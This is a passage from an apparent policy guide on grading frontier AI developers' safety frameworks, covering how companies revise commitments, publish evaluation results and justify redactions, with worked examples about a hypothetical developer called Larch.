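Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a harder case. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the older policy as including a commitment to pause. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry and said it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its serious competitors have strong safety measures.

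Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that governments had acted slowly and that some of the strongest security measures might be impossible for a company to achieve alone. The blogger thezvi was unpersuaded, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments in favor of arguments that seem reasonable to itself. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

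A company that weakens its framework and explains why should score better on transparency than one that does so silently, as long as both still lose all the points for the dropped commitment. Suppose a pledge to pause is worth 4 points and the handling of revisions is worth 2. A company that keeps the pledge loses nothing, one that drops it and explains why loses 4, and one that drops it silently loses 6. If both companies that dropped it lost 6, explaining would bring a company bad headlines and no credit. If an explanation could win back all 4 points, a company that dropped the pledge could score as well as one that kept it.

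The explanation also has to make clear what was removed, and Anthropic did this less well. Its announcement never uses the word "pause", whereas Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in its first sentence that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic promises in the policy to record the differences from the previous version in a change log, but the entry for version 3.0 has only two sentences, one calling it a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to the announcement. Anthropic also published a redline, a copy marking every insertion and deletion, for version 2.2 and for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but its updates page lists none for version 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would be almost unreadable, so a table showing what became of each old commitment would have been more useful.

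### What the law requires, and who publishes nothing

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. If a developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. An unannounced revision by a covered company could now break the law as well as lose marks. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fines also give companies a reason to write vaguely, because statements about what a company "may" do are hard to violate.

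Under the European Union's Code of Practice, signatories give their full framework to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only if and as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company can therefore comply fully while publishing very little for an outside grader to read. The grader should grade the public text and record separately that a regulator has the full framework.

Legal duties have also led companies to publish a second document alongside their voluntary framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary one because it was more comprehensive. If California's duty to justify changes applies only to the compliance document, a company could rewrite its better-known policy without being legally required to explain why. Graders should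 name the document they graded and check whether the two conflict.

Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised a framework under the Seoul commitments but didn't publish one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

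A missing framework should get zero, because leaving the company out of the table makes both it and the industry look better. The median score of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded was 18%. Adding the six missing ones at zero would lower the median to 13.5%.

### Marking change logs, archives and notice

Each item in this guide gets 100%, 50% or 0%, and the mark for revisions is the average.

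| Item | 100% | 50% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change log | Lists every changed commitment with its old wording, new wording and a reason, including commitments the company dropped | Describes the main changes or links to an explanation, but leaves readers to find what has gone | No log, or one that hides a weakening |
| Archived versions | Every past version online and dated, with a redline or table of changes | Past versions online, but no comparison | Only the current version online |
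| Notice of changes | Public notice before the change takes effect, and before any release that depends on it | Notice on the day it takes effect | Later notice or none |

The grader should compare the texts as well as read the log. When Anthropic issued version 2.1 of its policy in March 2025, it announced on its updates page a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It disclosed only in the policy's change log that it had also dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

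Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a good model for archiving. The page keeps former safety goals in their original wording, with the date Anthropic set each one, its target date and its outcome. It also helps to repeat changes where people will see them, as Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does in a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

Timing matters most when a company is about to release a model. Larch's second model broke into 9 networks. If Larch raised its threshold from 5 networks to 10 and released the model that afternoon, even a perfect change log would come too late for anyone to object before the release. A company that took all 30 days California allows to publish a change could obey the law and still get 0% for notice.

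Anthropic's version 2.2 would get 83% under this guide. It narrowed a security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders in the same month that Anthropic put the standard into effect. But the company quoted the old wording, gave its reasons and published a redline, so the version loses marks only because the notice has the same date as the change. Version 3.0 would get 50% on each item, even though its explanation is much longer.

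## Grading the publication of assessment results

Companies publish their results in several kinds of document, and a grader needs to know which ones to expect before marking any as missing.

### What there is to publish

Companies most often publish assessment results in a model report, also called a model card or system card. It accompanies a new model and gives the results of the company's safety tests, such as tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A risk report, like the one Anthropic published in August 2026, covers the dangers of a company's models more broadly and doesn't have to be published alongside a new model.

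Either document can leave out safeguard tests, even though a release often depends on them. Larch's second model broke into 9 networks, well over the threshold of 5, so the release decision then depended on how many of 100 attack requests the filters stopped.

A company can also publish its reasons for a release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for writing model reports, quotes OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each risk category and "our reasoning for the deployment decision". Readers need the reasoning because test results often conflict, and a list of scores doesn't show which ones the company relied on.

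Models that a company uses only internally are easy to miss because they have no launch for a report to accompany. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. A grader can look for a commitment to report on such models on a fixed schedule, or whenever staff begin using one widely.

### The promise to publish

Stelling and colleagues give full marks for sharing results only to frameworks that include a promise to publish every assessment under preset criteria and to notify the authorities.

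Requiring developers to publish all their results guards against selective reporting. Suppose a developer runs four independent tests on a dangerous model, and each has an even chance of making the model look safe. If the developer can choose what to publish after seeing the results, it will have at least one reassuring result to show 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). If it has to publish all four, every result will be reassuring only 6% of the time.

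These were the best scores in 2025:

| Company | Score | Commitment in its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Shares summaries of its evaluations with the public and staff, and also reports to government bodies and its board. Notifies an authority if a model needs more than the company's baseline protections. |
| OpenAI | 75% | Publishes the factors behind its decisions "for major deployments". Makes no promise to alert anyone if a model reaches its highest capability level. |
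| Microsoft | 75% | Publishes information about "the capabilities and limitations of the model", and seems to share details of its safeguards with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | Aims to tell governments when a model reaches a threshold and poses a "material risk to overall public safety". Makes no promise to publish results. |

Several other companies scored 25% or 0%. Stelling and colleagues also report combined scores for the four companies in the table, which are lower, at 77%, 64%, 64% and 43%. Sharing counts for 85% of the combined score and non-interference for 15%, and every company scored zero on non-interference. Anthropic's combined score is therefore 0.85 × 90%, or about 77%.

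Google DeepMind earned its 50% for what it hopes to tell governments. On publication alone, its framework would get 0%.

### What companies have published

Google DeepMind published a report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in June 2025, but the report did not raise the company's score because SaferAI graded only the text of frameworks.

A rubric that ignores conduct can also protect a company's score. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one only the following month. Grok 4 had exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in xAI's own draft framework, so outsiders had particular reason to want its test results on release day. The delay did not directly affect xAI's framework score.

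A grader can avoid both problems by giving one mark for the promise and another for what the company published about its latest major release. Lateness should reduce the second mark substantially, since nobody can use a late report to object before customers get the model. A simple rule is to halve the mark for any report published after release. A report worth 60% would get 60% on release day and 30% a month later, and a company that never published one would get 0%.

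The law now sets a minimum in some places. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A covered company that did what xAI did with Grok 4 would now be breaking the law. But because the law requires only summaries, a company could probably comply with a few paragraphs that would score badly on a detailed checklist. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, companies must send the full text of their model reports to the AI Office, as they do with frameworks, but need to publish at most a summary.

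*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on conduct. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies filled in their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The researchers then sent the results to the companies, which could correct them or disclose more. The average final score was 40.69, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and the image company Midjourney lowest at 14.

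Companies disclosed much more about their models' abilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published enough code and prompts for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed tests of how well their safeguards worked.

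The overall score is a poor guide for someone grading safety frameworks, because most of the index covers other matters, such as training data, energy use and customers. The five indicators on risks and the five on safeguards built into the model are much closer to the subject. IBM met nine of these ten, Anthropic and OpenAI seven each, Google three, Meta one and xAI none. Writer, which makes AI for businesses, ranked in the top three overall but met only four, fewer than OpenAI, which ranked in the middle group.

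The average score fell about 17 points from 58 in 2024, but Wan and colleagues had also made the index harder, keeping only nine indicators unchanged and introducing 55 new ones. The fall therefore can't be read simply as a decline in openness. Companies' willingness to take part is a clearer sign. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

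By 2026, publishing some kind of model card had become common. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards, covers 28 models that nine developers, including xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, released between April 2025 and September 2026. Publishing a card is therefore weaker evidence about a company than it was when Grok 4 came out. A card's length is also weak evidence. Free Systems lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, and a reader could search a document that long for an hour and still not know whether a key detail was missing.

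Quality still varies widely. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four companies an F. In its recommendations for xAI, the institute cited "gaping holes" in the company's evaluations, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research. These grades reflect both the testing and its disclosure, so they can't replace a separate mark for publication.

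### What makes a result usable

STREAM is the most detailed checklist for grading published assessment results. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the developers built and graded the test, how they got the model to perform, how it scored, what the score can be compared with, and how the company interpreted it. A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for also meeting the rest. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no test has to meet all 28.

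McCaslin and colleagues drew up the STREAM standard with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, for chemical and biological risks. They think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cyberattacks. A company gets credit only for details in the model report itself, not for those in other papers. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, an outside body can confirm in the report that it has seen the detail. STREAM measures only reporting, so a company could meet every criterion while describing a badly designed test or a dangerous model.

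Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial. For most tests, two of them marked the report separately before all three met to settle disagreements. They sent their findings to the companies for comment.

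Their cases show how much a missing detail can change a reader's conclusion. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. When SecureBio, the test's developer, later had both models pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the equal scores from the easier version would have concluded that o3 was no more dangerous than o1. OpenAI was hardly concealing the difference in format, since it had disclosed the version it used and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method.

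A sample question helps readers understand what a test measures. Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Companies may worry that publishing questions will help attackers or let the answers leak into training data. Reed and colleagues reply that a company can black out the name of a pathogen, and that one question reveals far less than a whole test.

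Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, well below the human experts' 62%. Its score rises to 63.7% when it gets extra supporting software, more computing time and five attempts, of which the testers keep the best. A company that published only the first figure could truthfully report that its model did worse than the experts.

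The experts' score is the baseline for judging the model's score. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other studies and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison still needs care because the humans had taken the harder version of the virology test.

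A company should also publish its pass mark and the date it was set. Larch's threshold of 5 networks counts for much more if Larch chose it before seeing the score. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three companies had specified which results would have led it to a different conclusion. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, but readers couldn't tell how many the model would have had to cross. A company may reasonably prefer to weigh all the evidence together, but it can still say beforehand what kind of evidence would worry it and explain later if it changes its mind.

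Finally, a score should include a measure of uncertainty. Larch's first model got into 4 of 20 networks, and a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 8% to 42%, well below and well above the 25% threshold. Most readers would not infer so wide a range from "4 out of 20" alone.

The three real reports had different gaps:

| Detail | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Claude Opus 4 |
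|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert score on the virology test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence interval on the virology test | Yes | No | No |
| Sample question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities | No | No | No |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory knowledge, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one of the three companies, so they could improve their reporting a good deal by copying one another. Some of the missing details, such as the number of questions, were already in the papers that introduced the tests.

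### Marking one report

Suppose Larch publishes a short report alongside its second model in 2026. The table applies ten items, adapted from STREAM, to both of Larch's tests. STREAM doesn't cover safeguard tests, but a reader needs much the same information about them.

| Item | Break-in test | Filter test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat the test relates to | 0.5: amateur criminals attacking small firms, but no reason why these networks are a good substitute | 0: not given |
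| Sample task | 0: none | 0: none |
| Number of tasks and scoring | 1: 20 networks, and the model must open a hidden file in each | 0.5: 100 requests, but no definition of a "stopped" request |
| Version tested | 0.5: an earlier version with filters off, with no estimate of how it differs from the final one | 1: the version on sale |
| How hard testers pushed | 0.5: one try, a plain prompt and common hacking tools, but no time limit or prompt text | 0: nothing on the testers' skill or methods |
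| Score | 1: 9 of 20 | 1: 96 of 100 |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | 0: none | 0: none |
| Comparison | 0.5: professional testers averaged 12, but no details about them | 0: none |
| Pass mark set beforehand | 1: 5 networks, from the framework | 1: 95 requests, from the framework |
| Conclusion and its effect on release | 1: threshold reached, so filters required | 1: filters passed, so model released |
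| Total | 6 out of 10 | 4.5 out of 10 |

45% is a better mark for the report than the 52.5% average. Larch had already accepted that the model was dangerous enough to need filters, so the release depended entirely on the filter test, which Larch described less well than the break-in test. If the model had stayed below 5 networks, the release would have depended on the break-in test instead, and the mark would have been 60%.

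The missing uncertainty matters because the filters' true rate could easily be below the required 95%. With 96 of 100 requests stopped, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 98%. Outside reviewers should decide whether Larch was right to release the model, but nobody would have known to raise the question without the two numbers.

Larch could raise the filter test's mark without running another experiment. Publishing an interval, the number of runs and a representative sample request with the dangerous parts blacked out would add 2 points, bringing the mark to 65%.

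### Does scoring disclosure punish candor?

A company that publishes a full report gives its critics more to criticize. Reed and colleagues, for example, chose three of the most detailed reports available and publicly listed those reports' failings. Companies that had published no report, or one with too little detail to compare, weren't on the list. Wan and colleagues add that disclosing a risk could also make a company more liable if the risk later harms someone.

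Whether disclosure helps or hurts a company's grade depends partly on how graders award points. If a grader starts every company at 100 and deducts 10 for each flaw, a company with three visible flaws gets 70, while a rival that published one vague sentence may keep its 100. If the grader starts at zero and gives credit for each item disclosed, as STREAM does, the first company might get 60 and the rival 5. Companies with no report should get zero, just as those with no framework do.

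It also helps to keep the mark for disclosure separate from any judgment of what the company disclosed. Otherwise a company could improve its transparency grade by hiding its worst result. Larch should get the same credit for publishing a score of 9 networks as for publishing a score of 2. If the 9 makes the model look dangerous, the marks for safety should reflect that.

Graders can also give companies a chance to respond, which gives companies some reward for engaging with their critics. In the transparency index, companies gained 9.71 points on average between their initial and final scores, mostly because they corrected the record or disclosed more. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored considerably higher, though this may be partly because more open companies were more willing to take part.

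These replies address unfair grading, but a journalist or a lawyer can still use whatever a company publishes, even if the grader is lenient. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about a company whose model might help someone build a weapon, because that company has much more to lose from an honest result. Wan and colleagues found that five leading developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle of the index, and suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

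A grade can shame a company into publishing something, but it may not persuade the company to publish damaging results. The companies with the worst results have the strongest reason to withhold them. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. A legal duty to publish works better because it also applies to a company's rivals, so a candid company is no longer the only one disclosing its bad results. A grader should therefore give little extra credit for a summary that the law already requires, and save most of the marks for the details needed to check it.

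## Deciding what a company may justifiably withhold

Some of the details that let outsiders check a result could also help someone do harm. If Larch published the prompts and tools with which its second model broke into 9 networks, researchers could repeat the test, but criminals could also copy the attack. The grader has to judge a company's reasons for secrecy, because deducting points for every gap would encourage companies to publish such material, and accepting every excuse would let them hide bad results. Most of these reasons justify withholding less information than a company might like.

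### Five grounds and how to test them

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. The case for withholding it is strong because a company can't undo publication or choose its readers. Suppose one reader in 10,000 is willing and able to carry out an attack from written instructions. If 10,000 people read the report, there is about a 63% chance that they include at least one such person.

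To test the claim, a grader can ask what an attacker could do with the passage that they couldn't do without it. Larch's prompts might help an attacker a great deal, while the score of 9 out of 20 would hardly help at all. The claim usually fails for information that is already easy to find. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) similarly excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk information that a model provides if substantially similar information is publicly accessible elsewhere. But a grader shouldn't reject a claim only because the information is easy to find, since collecting scattered facts into one clear account can itself help an attacker.

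It is harder to decide whether a company may withhold bad safeguard results. If Larch's filters stopped only 60 of 100 attack requests, criminals would learn from the published number which model to use. That is a reason to withhold the number while the weak filters are in use, but not afterwards. Larch could also avoid the problem by fixing the filters before selling the model.

Companies have an equally strong reason to withhold security details. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, can run it without the company's filters. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that knowledge of a company's suppliers, security systems and internal procedures could help attackers find weaknesses. It is fair to withhold a passage that describes how to get around the defenses,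 but not one that describes what they should achieve. Larch can tell the public which kinds of attacker it aims to keep out, and that an outside firm tried to break in, without naming the product that guards its servers. Amazon published much more than that in its framework, which has nearly three pages on security measures. The reason for secrecy also weakens with time, since a flaw is much less useful to attackers once the company has fixed it.

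Even a grader who cares only about safety should let companies keep some commercial secrets. If reporting a test meant giving away the training method behind the model, companies would have a reason to run fewer tests or write less down. Graders should judge a request to withhold a passage by how publishing it would cost the company money. The request is justified if a rival could use the passage to copy a technique, but if the company would lose customers because they learned that the product was less safe than they thought, it is only protecting its reputation.

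Competitors' disclosures also help show what a company may justifiably withhold. Stelling and colleagues point out that one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against claims that the measure is impractical. Similarly, one company's decision to publish information is evidence against claims that such information must stay secret. OpenAI and Anthropic both published human experts' scores on a virology test in 2025, so another developer would struggle to call that kind of figure a trade secret.

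Personal data is the narrowest of the five grounds. A report might identify an employee who objected to a release, a user whose conversation appears as an example of misuse, or a scientist whose work on biological weapons tests could make them a target. Removing the name usually protects the person, so this ground almost never justifies withholding a finding. Readers still need to know that the tester was, say, a virologist with ten years of laboratory experience. If only three people fit that description, the company can make it vaguer. The name of a testing firm isn't personal data.

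Finally, a company may withhold methods that would speed up rival developers. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions to a November 2026 assessment by METR, an independent evaluator. Disclosing such methods could harm the public as well as the company. If one company explains how it used AI to double the speed of its research, several others may do the same, and all of them could reach dangerous abilities before anyone has adequate safeguards. This claim is hard to test because the secrecy that might protect the public also protects the company's lead. One check is whether the company keeps the method secret even when that is inconvenient, such as when recruiting researchers or advertising a product. Another is whether it shows the method to people who don't build models, since fear of rivals is a poor reason to keep the full text from a government office or a well-vetted evaluator.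 The company can also disclose that its research has doubled in speed without explaining how.

### How rules and rubrics treat the conflict

The Seoul commitments, in AGORA's copy, exempt companies from public transparency where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The wording leaves unclear whether this balancing also applies to risk. If it doesn't, even a slight increase in risk excuses a company from publishing. Either way, the company itself decides whether the exception applies. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including its home government, but only "as appropriate".

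SB 53 has a stricter rule for documents that developers publish to comply with it. Each redaction must be necessary for one of the purposes the law lists, and the developer must describe the redaction's "character and justification" as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The EU's Code of Practice (artificialintelligenceact.eu) relies more on the regulator.

| Source | What a company may leave out | Does it have to explain the gap? | Who gets the full text? |
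|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Details that would increase risk, and commercial details if the harm outweighs the benefit to society | No | Trusted actors, "as appropriate" |
| SaferAI's rubric | Dangerous information in risk models, and sensitive information in outside reports on safeguards against misuse | No | Not specified |
| SB 53 | What it must withhold to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey other laws | Yes | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep it for five years |
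| EU Code of Practice | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | No | The AI Office, except where national security law requires redactions |

The Californian and European rules have opposite weaknesses. Under SB 53, readers can see that something is missing and roughly why, but no official has to read the missing passage. Under the EU Code, the AI Office gets the full model report, which must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, but the company can remove passages from the public summary without saying so. A company that publishes a summary must still describe the results of its risk assessment and its safeguards at a high level.

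A company can also easily get around SB 53's redaction rule by leaving a detail out of the required summary instead of redacting it. Larch could black out a paragraph and explain why, or it could write a shorter summary with no visible gaps. Graders should count the information as missing in both cases. Otherwise a company that marks its redactions will look more secretive than one that omits the same details without saying so.

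The legal commentator Andrea Martinez notes that SB 53 lets a developer redact its own trade secrets, but a report may also contain a supplier's information that a contract forbids the developer to disclose. The developer might argue that it has to redact this information to comply with other laws, though it is uncertain which justifications would be enough. A grader doesn't need to settle the legal question. If a contract with a data supplier prevents Larch from publishing a test question, Larch can name the contract as its reason and publish a similar question of its own.

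A redaction can also make the rest of a document misleading. Suppose Larch reports that its filters stopped 96 of 100 requests and blacks out the next sentence, which explains that they stopped only 40 of 100 when the testers wrote in Portuguese. The remaining text is true, but readers will overestimate how well the filters work. California law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so this redaction might be illegal even if Larch marked it.

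### When the rubric has no rule

SaferAI's criterion for sharing results calls for companies to publish every assessment and lists no exceptions. Homewood and colleagues, by contrast, rate evaluation results as highly confidential in their list of evidence a reviewer might examine. A grader may therefore encounter a framework that promises to publish "all results except dangerous details" and have no rule for marking it.

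If the grader reads the criterion literally, the framework loses marks for a sensible exception. But if the grader accepts any exception, a company could promise to publish everything "subject to confidentiality" and still get full marks. A reasonable compromise is to apply the exception from the most similar criterion. SaferAI allows companies to redact dangerous information from risk models, so the grader can allow the same for test results, but shouldn't add an exception for commercial secrets, which the criterion doesn't mention.

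The grader should write this ruling down before reading the frameworks and apply it to every company. Otherwise, the grader may be tempted to be generous to a company with a good reputation. If the ruling changes a mark, the grader can publish the mark under both readings. A drop from 100% to 90% on this criterion would lower the total in SaferAI's rubric by only about 0.1 points, but the ruling matters more to someone who grades transparency separately.

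### Different versions for different readers

Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different amounts of detail. Larch could publish the score and its conclusion, give the government the test methods as well, and let an outside evaluator read the attack logs on Larch's premises.

Other industries already publicize reviews while restricting access to the results. Homewood and colleagues mention that technology companies often advertise a security certificate but show the audit report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. A nuclear power plant can announce that it has had a peer review through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, even though the results are confidential. For reviews of AI frameworks, the most open arrangement Homewood and colleagues suggest is to publish a summary and give a fuller version to business customers, industry bodies and governments.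 Employees could also get a lightly redacted copy under a confidentiality agreement.

How much accountability this creates depends on what readers of the full text can do. A business customer who learns in confidence that Larch's filters are weak can refuse to buy the model but can't warn anyone else. A government may be able to order changes. If every reader of the full text has promised to keep quiet and none has power over the company, the public gains little. A grader should ask who reads each version and what they could do about a bad result.

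Sharing secrets with a government also carries risks. A July memo by FDD (2026), a national security research institute in Washington, points out that data a company has shared with an agency could be breached, subpoenaed, or used in a regulatory proceeding the company never anticipated. The memo concerns scan logs, which record security weaknesses in a computer system, but a log of Larch's attack tests would be at least as sensitive.

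California's SB 53 addresses part of this problem by exempting reports of safety incidents and internal-use risks from the state's public records law. It also limits access to the internal-use reports to staff who need to know. Officials may pass incident reports and employee reports to other parts of government, but according to Wilson Sonsini's *California enacts major AI safety legislation for frontier AI developers* (2025), they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. A company could reasonably reply that considering these risks doesn't prevent a leak. The risk of a leak is a good reason to withhold a working attack from officials who don't need it, but a weak reason to withhold the test results.

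### Checking a claim without seeing the material

The simplest way to check a withheld passage is to have a trusted person read it and report whether it supports the public claim. STREAM already accepts this for sensitive details. But the public has to trust that person, and the company has to give them access to the passage.

Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a color-blind friend doubts that they differ. Your friend repeatedly hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. If the balls differ in color, you can always tell whether your friend swapped them. If they were the same color, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.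 Your friend is eventually convinced that the balls differ but never learns which one is red.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a similar method for computer programs. One party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can verify that the result is correct without seeing the data. Larch could, in principle, run an agreed counting program on the log of its filter test and prove that the total was at least 95 without showing anyone the attack requests.

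Such a proof would show that the program had counted correctly but not, more importantly, that the log was real and the requests were challenging. The essay *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* considers zero-knowledge proofs ready for confidential data that is small in volume, readable by an algorithm and already known to be authentic. Larch's log might meet the first two conditions, but Larch wrote it and could have invented it. Someone independent would still have to run the test or watch it.

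According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met that May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure. Besides zero-knowledge proofs, they discussed recomputation (repeating a calculation to check it) and confidential computing (using special hardware to keep data private while a program runs on it). A grader can credit a company for using such methods, but shouldn't yet deduct marks from one that doesn't.

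When a company promises to release a passage later, it can use a much cheaper tool called a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different string. Larch could print the string for its full report in the public version. If it released the full text two years later, anyone could check that Larch hadn't altered it in the meantime. If the hidden part is short, Larch should first add a long random code to the file and reveal the code only with the full text. Otherwise, a reader who knew that only a whole number from 0 to 100 was missing could try all 101 possibilities until the string matched.

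### The risk of letting reviewers in

Companies have some reason to worry about who reads the full text. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In the case they describe, an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to get into the cloud storage of Capital One, an American bank, exposing sensitive customer data.

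The count is hard to interpret because it comes to only about 12 incidents a year among a very large number of firms, and reviewers are only one kind of third party. A more relevant measure is how much risk a few reviewers add to the risk from everyone who already has access. If 500 employees can see Larch's sensitive files all year, they have 26,000 person-weeks of access. Five reviewers who visit for two weeks add 10 person-weeks, or about 0.04%. Even if a reviewer were ten times as likely as an employee to misuse the files, the added risk would be only about 0.4%. This comparison somewhat understates the risk from reviewers, because they may ask for a list of every known weakness, which few employees see in one place.

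Homewood and colleagues describe protections that other sensitive industries use. A company can log every file a reviewer opens, divide the work so that no reviewer sees everything, and give each one access only to what their part requires. It can keep the most sensitive papers in a reading room, escort visitors, check equipment in and out, and vet reviewers much as it vets new employees. These measures take time and money, but banks and cloud computing companies routinely let private reviewers examine their security.

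None of these measures stops a reviewer from remembering a flaw. A reading room would not have helped Capital One much if the insider needed only to recall the misconfiguration. In such a case, the company is better protected by fixing the flaw quickly, which it can do because the reviewers found it.

Security concerns can justify limiting a review more easily than refusing one. Homewood and colleagues rate the confidentiality of 24 kinds of evidence and place only 8 in the highest category, including system logs, evaluation results and access to the weights. They place board minutes, approval emails and staff interviews in the middle category. A company that considers its logs too sensitive to share can still offer the other evidence. Anthropic already holds an outside certificate for its information security, and OpenAI has committed to third-party audits of its security controls, so neither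 could easily argue that admitting any outsiders is too dangerous.

### Marking a redaction

The grader can't read a passage the company has withheld, so the mark has to depend on how the company handles the omission. Each answer in this guide gets 100%, 50% or 0%.

| Question | 100% | 50% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the gap visible? | The company marks where it is and what kind of information is missing | A general notice that the report omits some details | No sign of a gap |
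| Has the company stated a ground? | A specific ground that passes its test | A plausible ground, but too vague or too broad for the whole passage | None, or one that fails its test |
| Has someone independent seen the full text? | Yes, and they confirm publicly that the cut is fair and doesn't mislead | Yes, but they have published nothing | No |
| Will the company release it later? | On a set date or after a stated event, or it gives a good reason for permanent secrecy | "When appropriate" | No plan |

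A redaction scores 0% if the document doesn't show that something was removed or if the ground for withholding it is not valid, whatever the other answers are. Otherwise, its score is the average of the four answers. The grader then gives the company that percentage of the points it would have earned by publishing the passage. A company loses no points for a fully justified redaction, so it has no incentive to publish something dangerous to get a better grade.

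A grader can look for unmarked gaps by comparing the report with a checklist of what it should contain and with the company's previous reports, since a figure that appeared last year but not this year may have been left out deliberately. Occasionally, describing a redaction would reveal the secret. The company can then describe it in general terms, and the word of an independent reader matters more.

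Suppose Larch publishes a report on its third model with three redactions.

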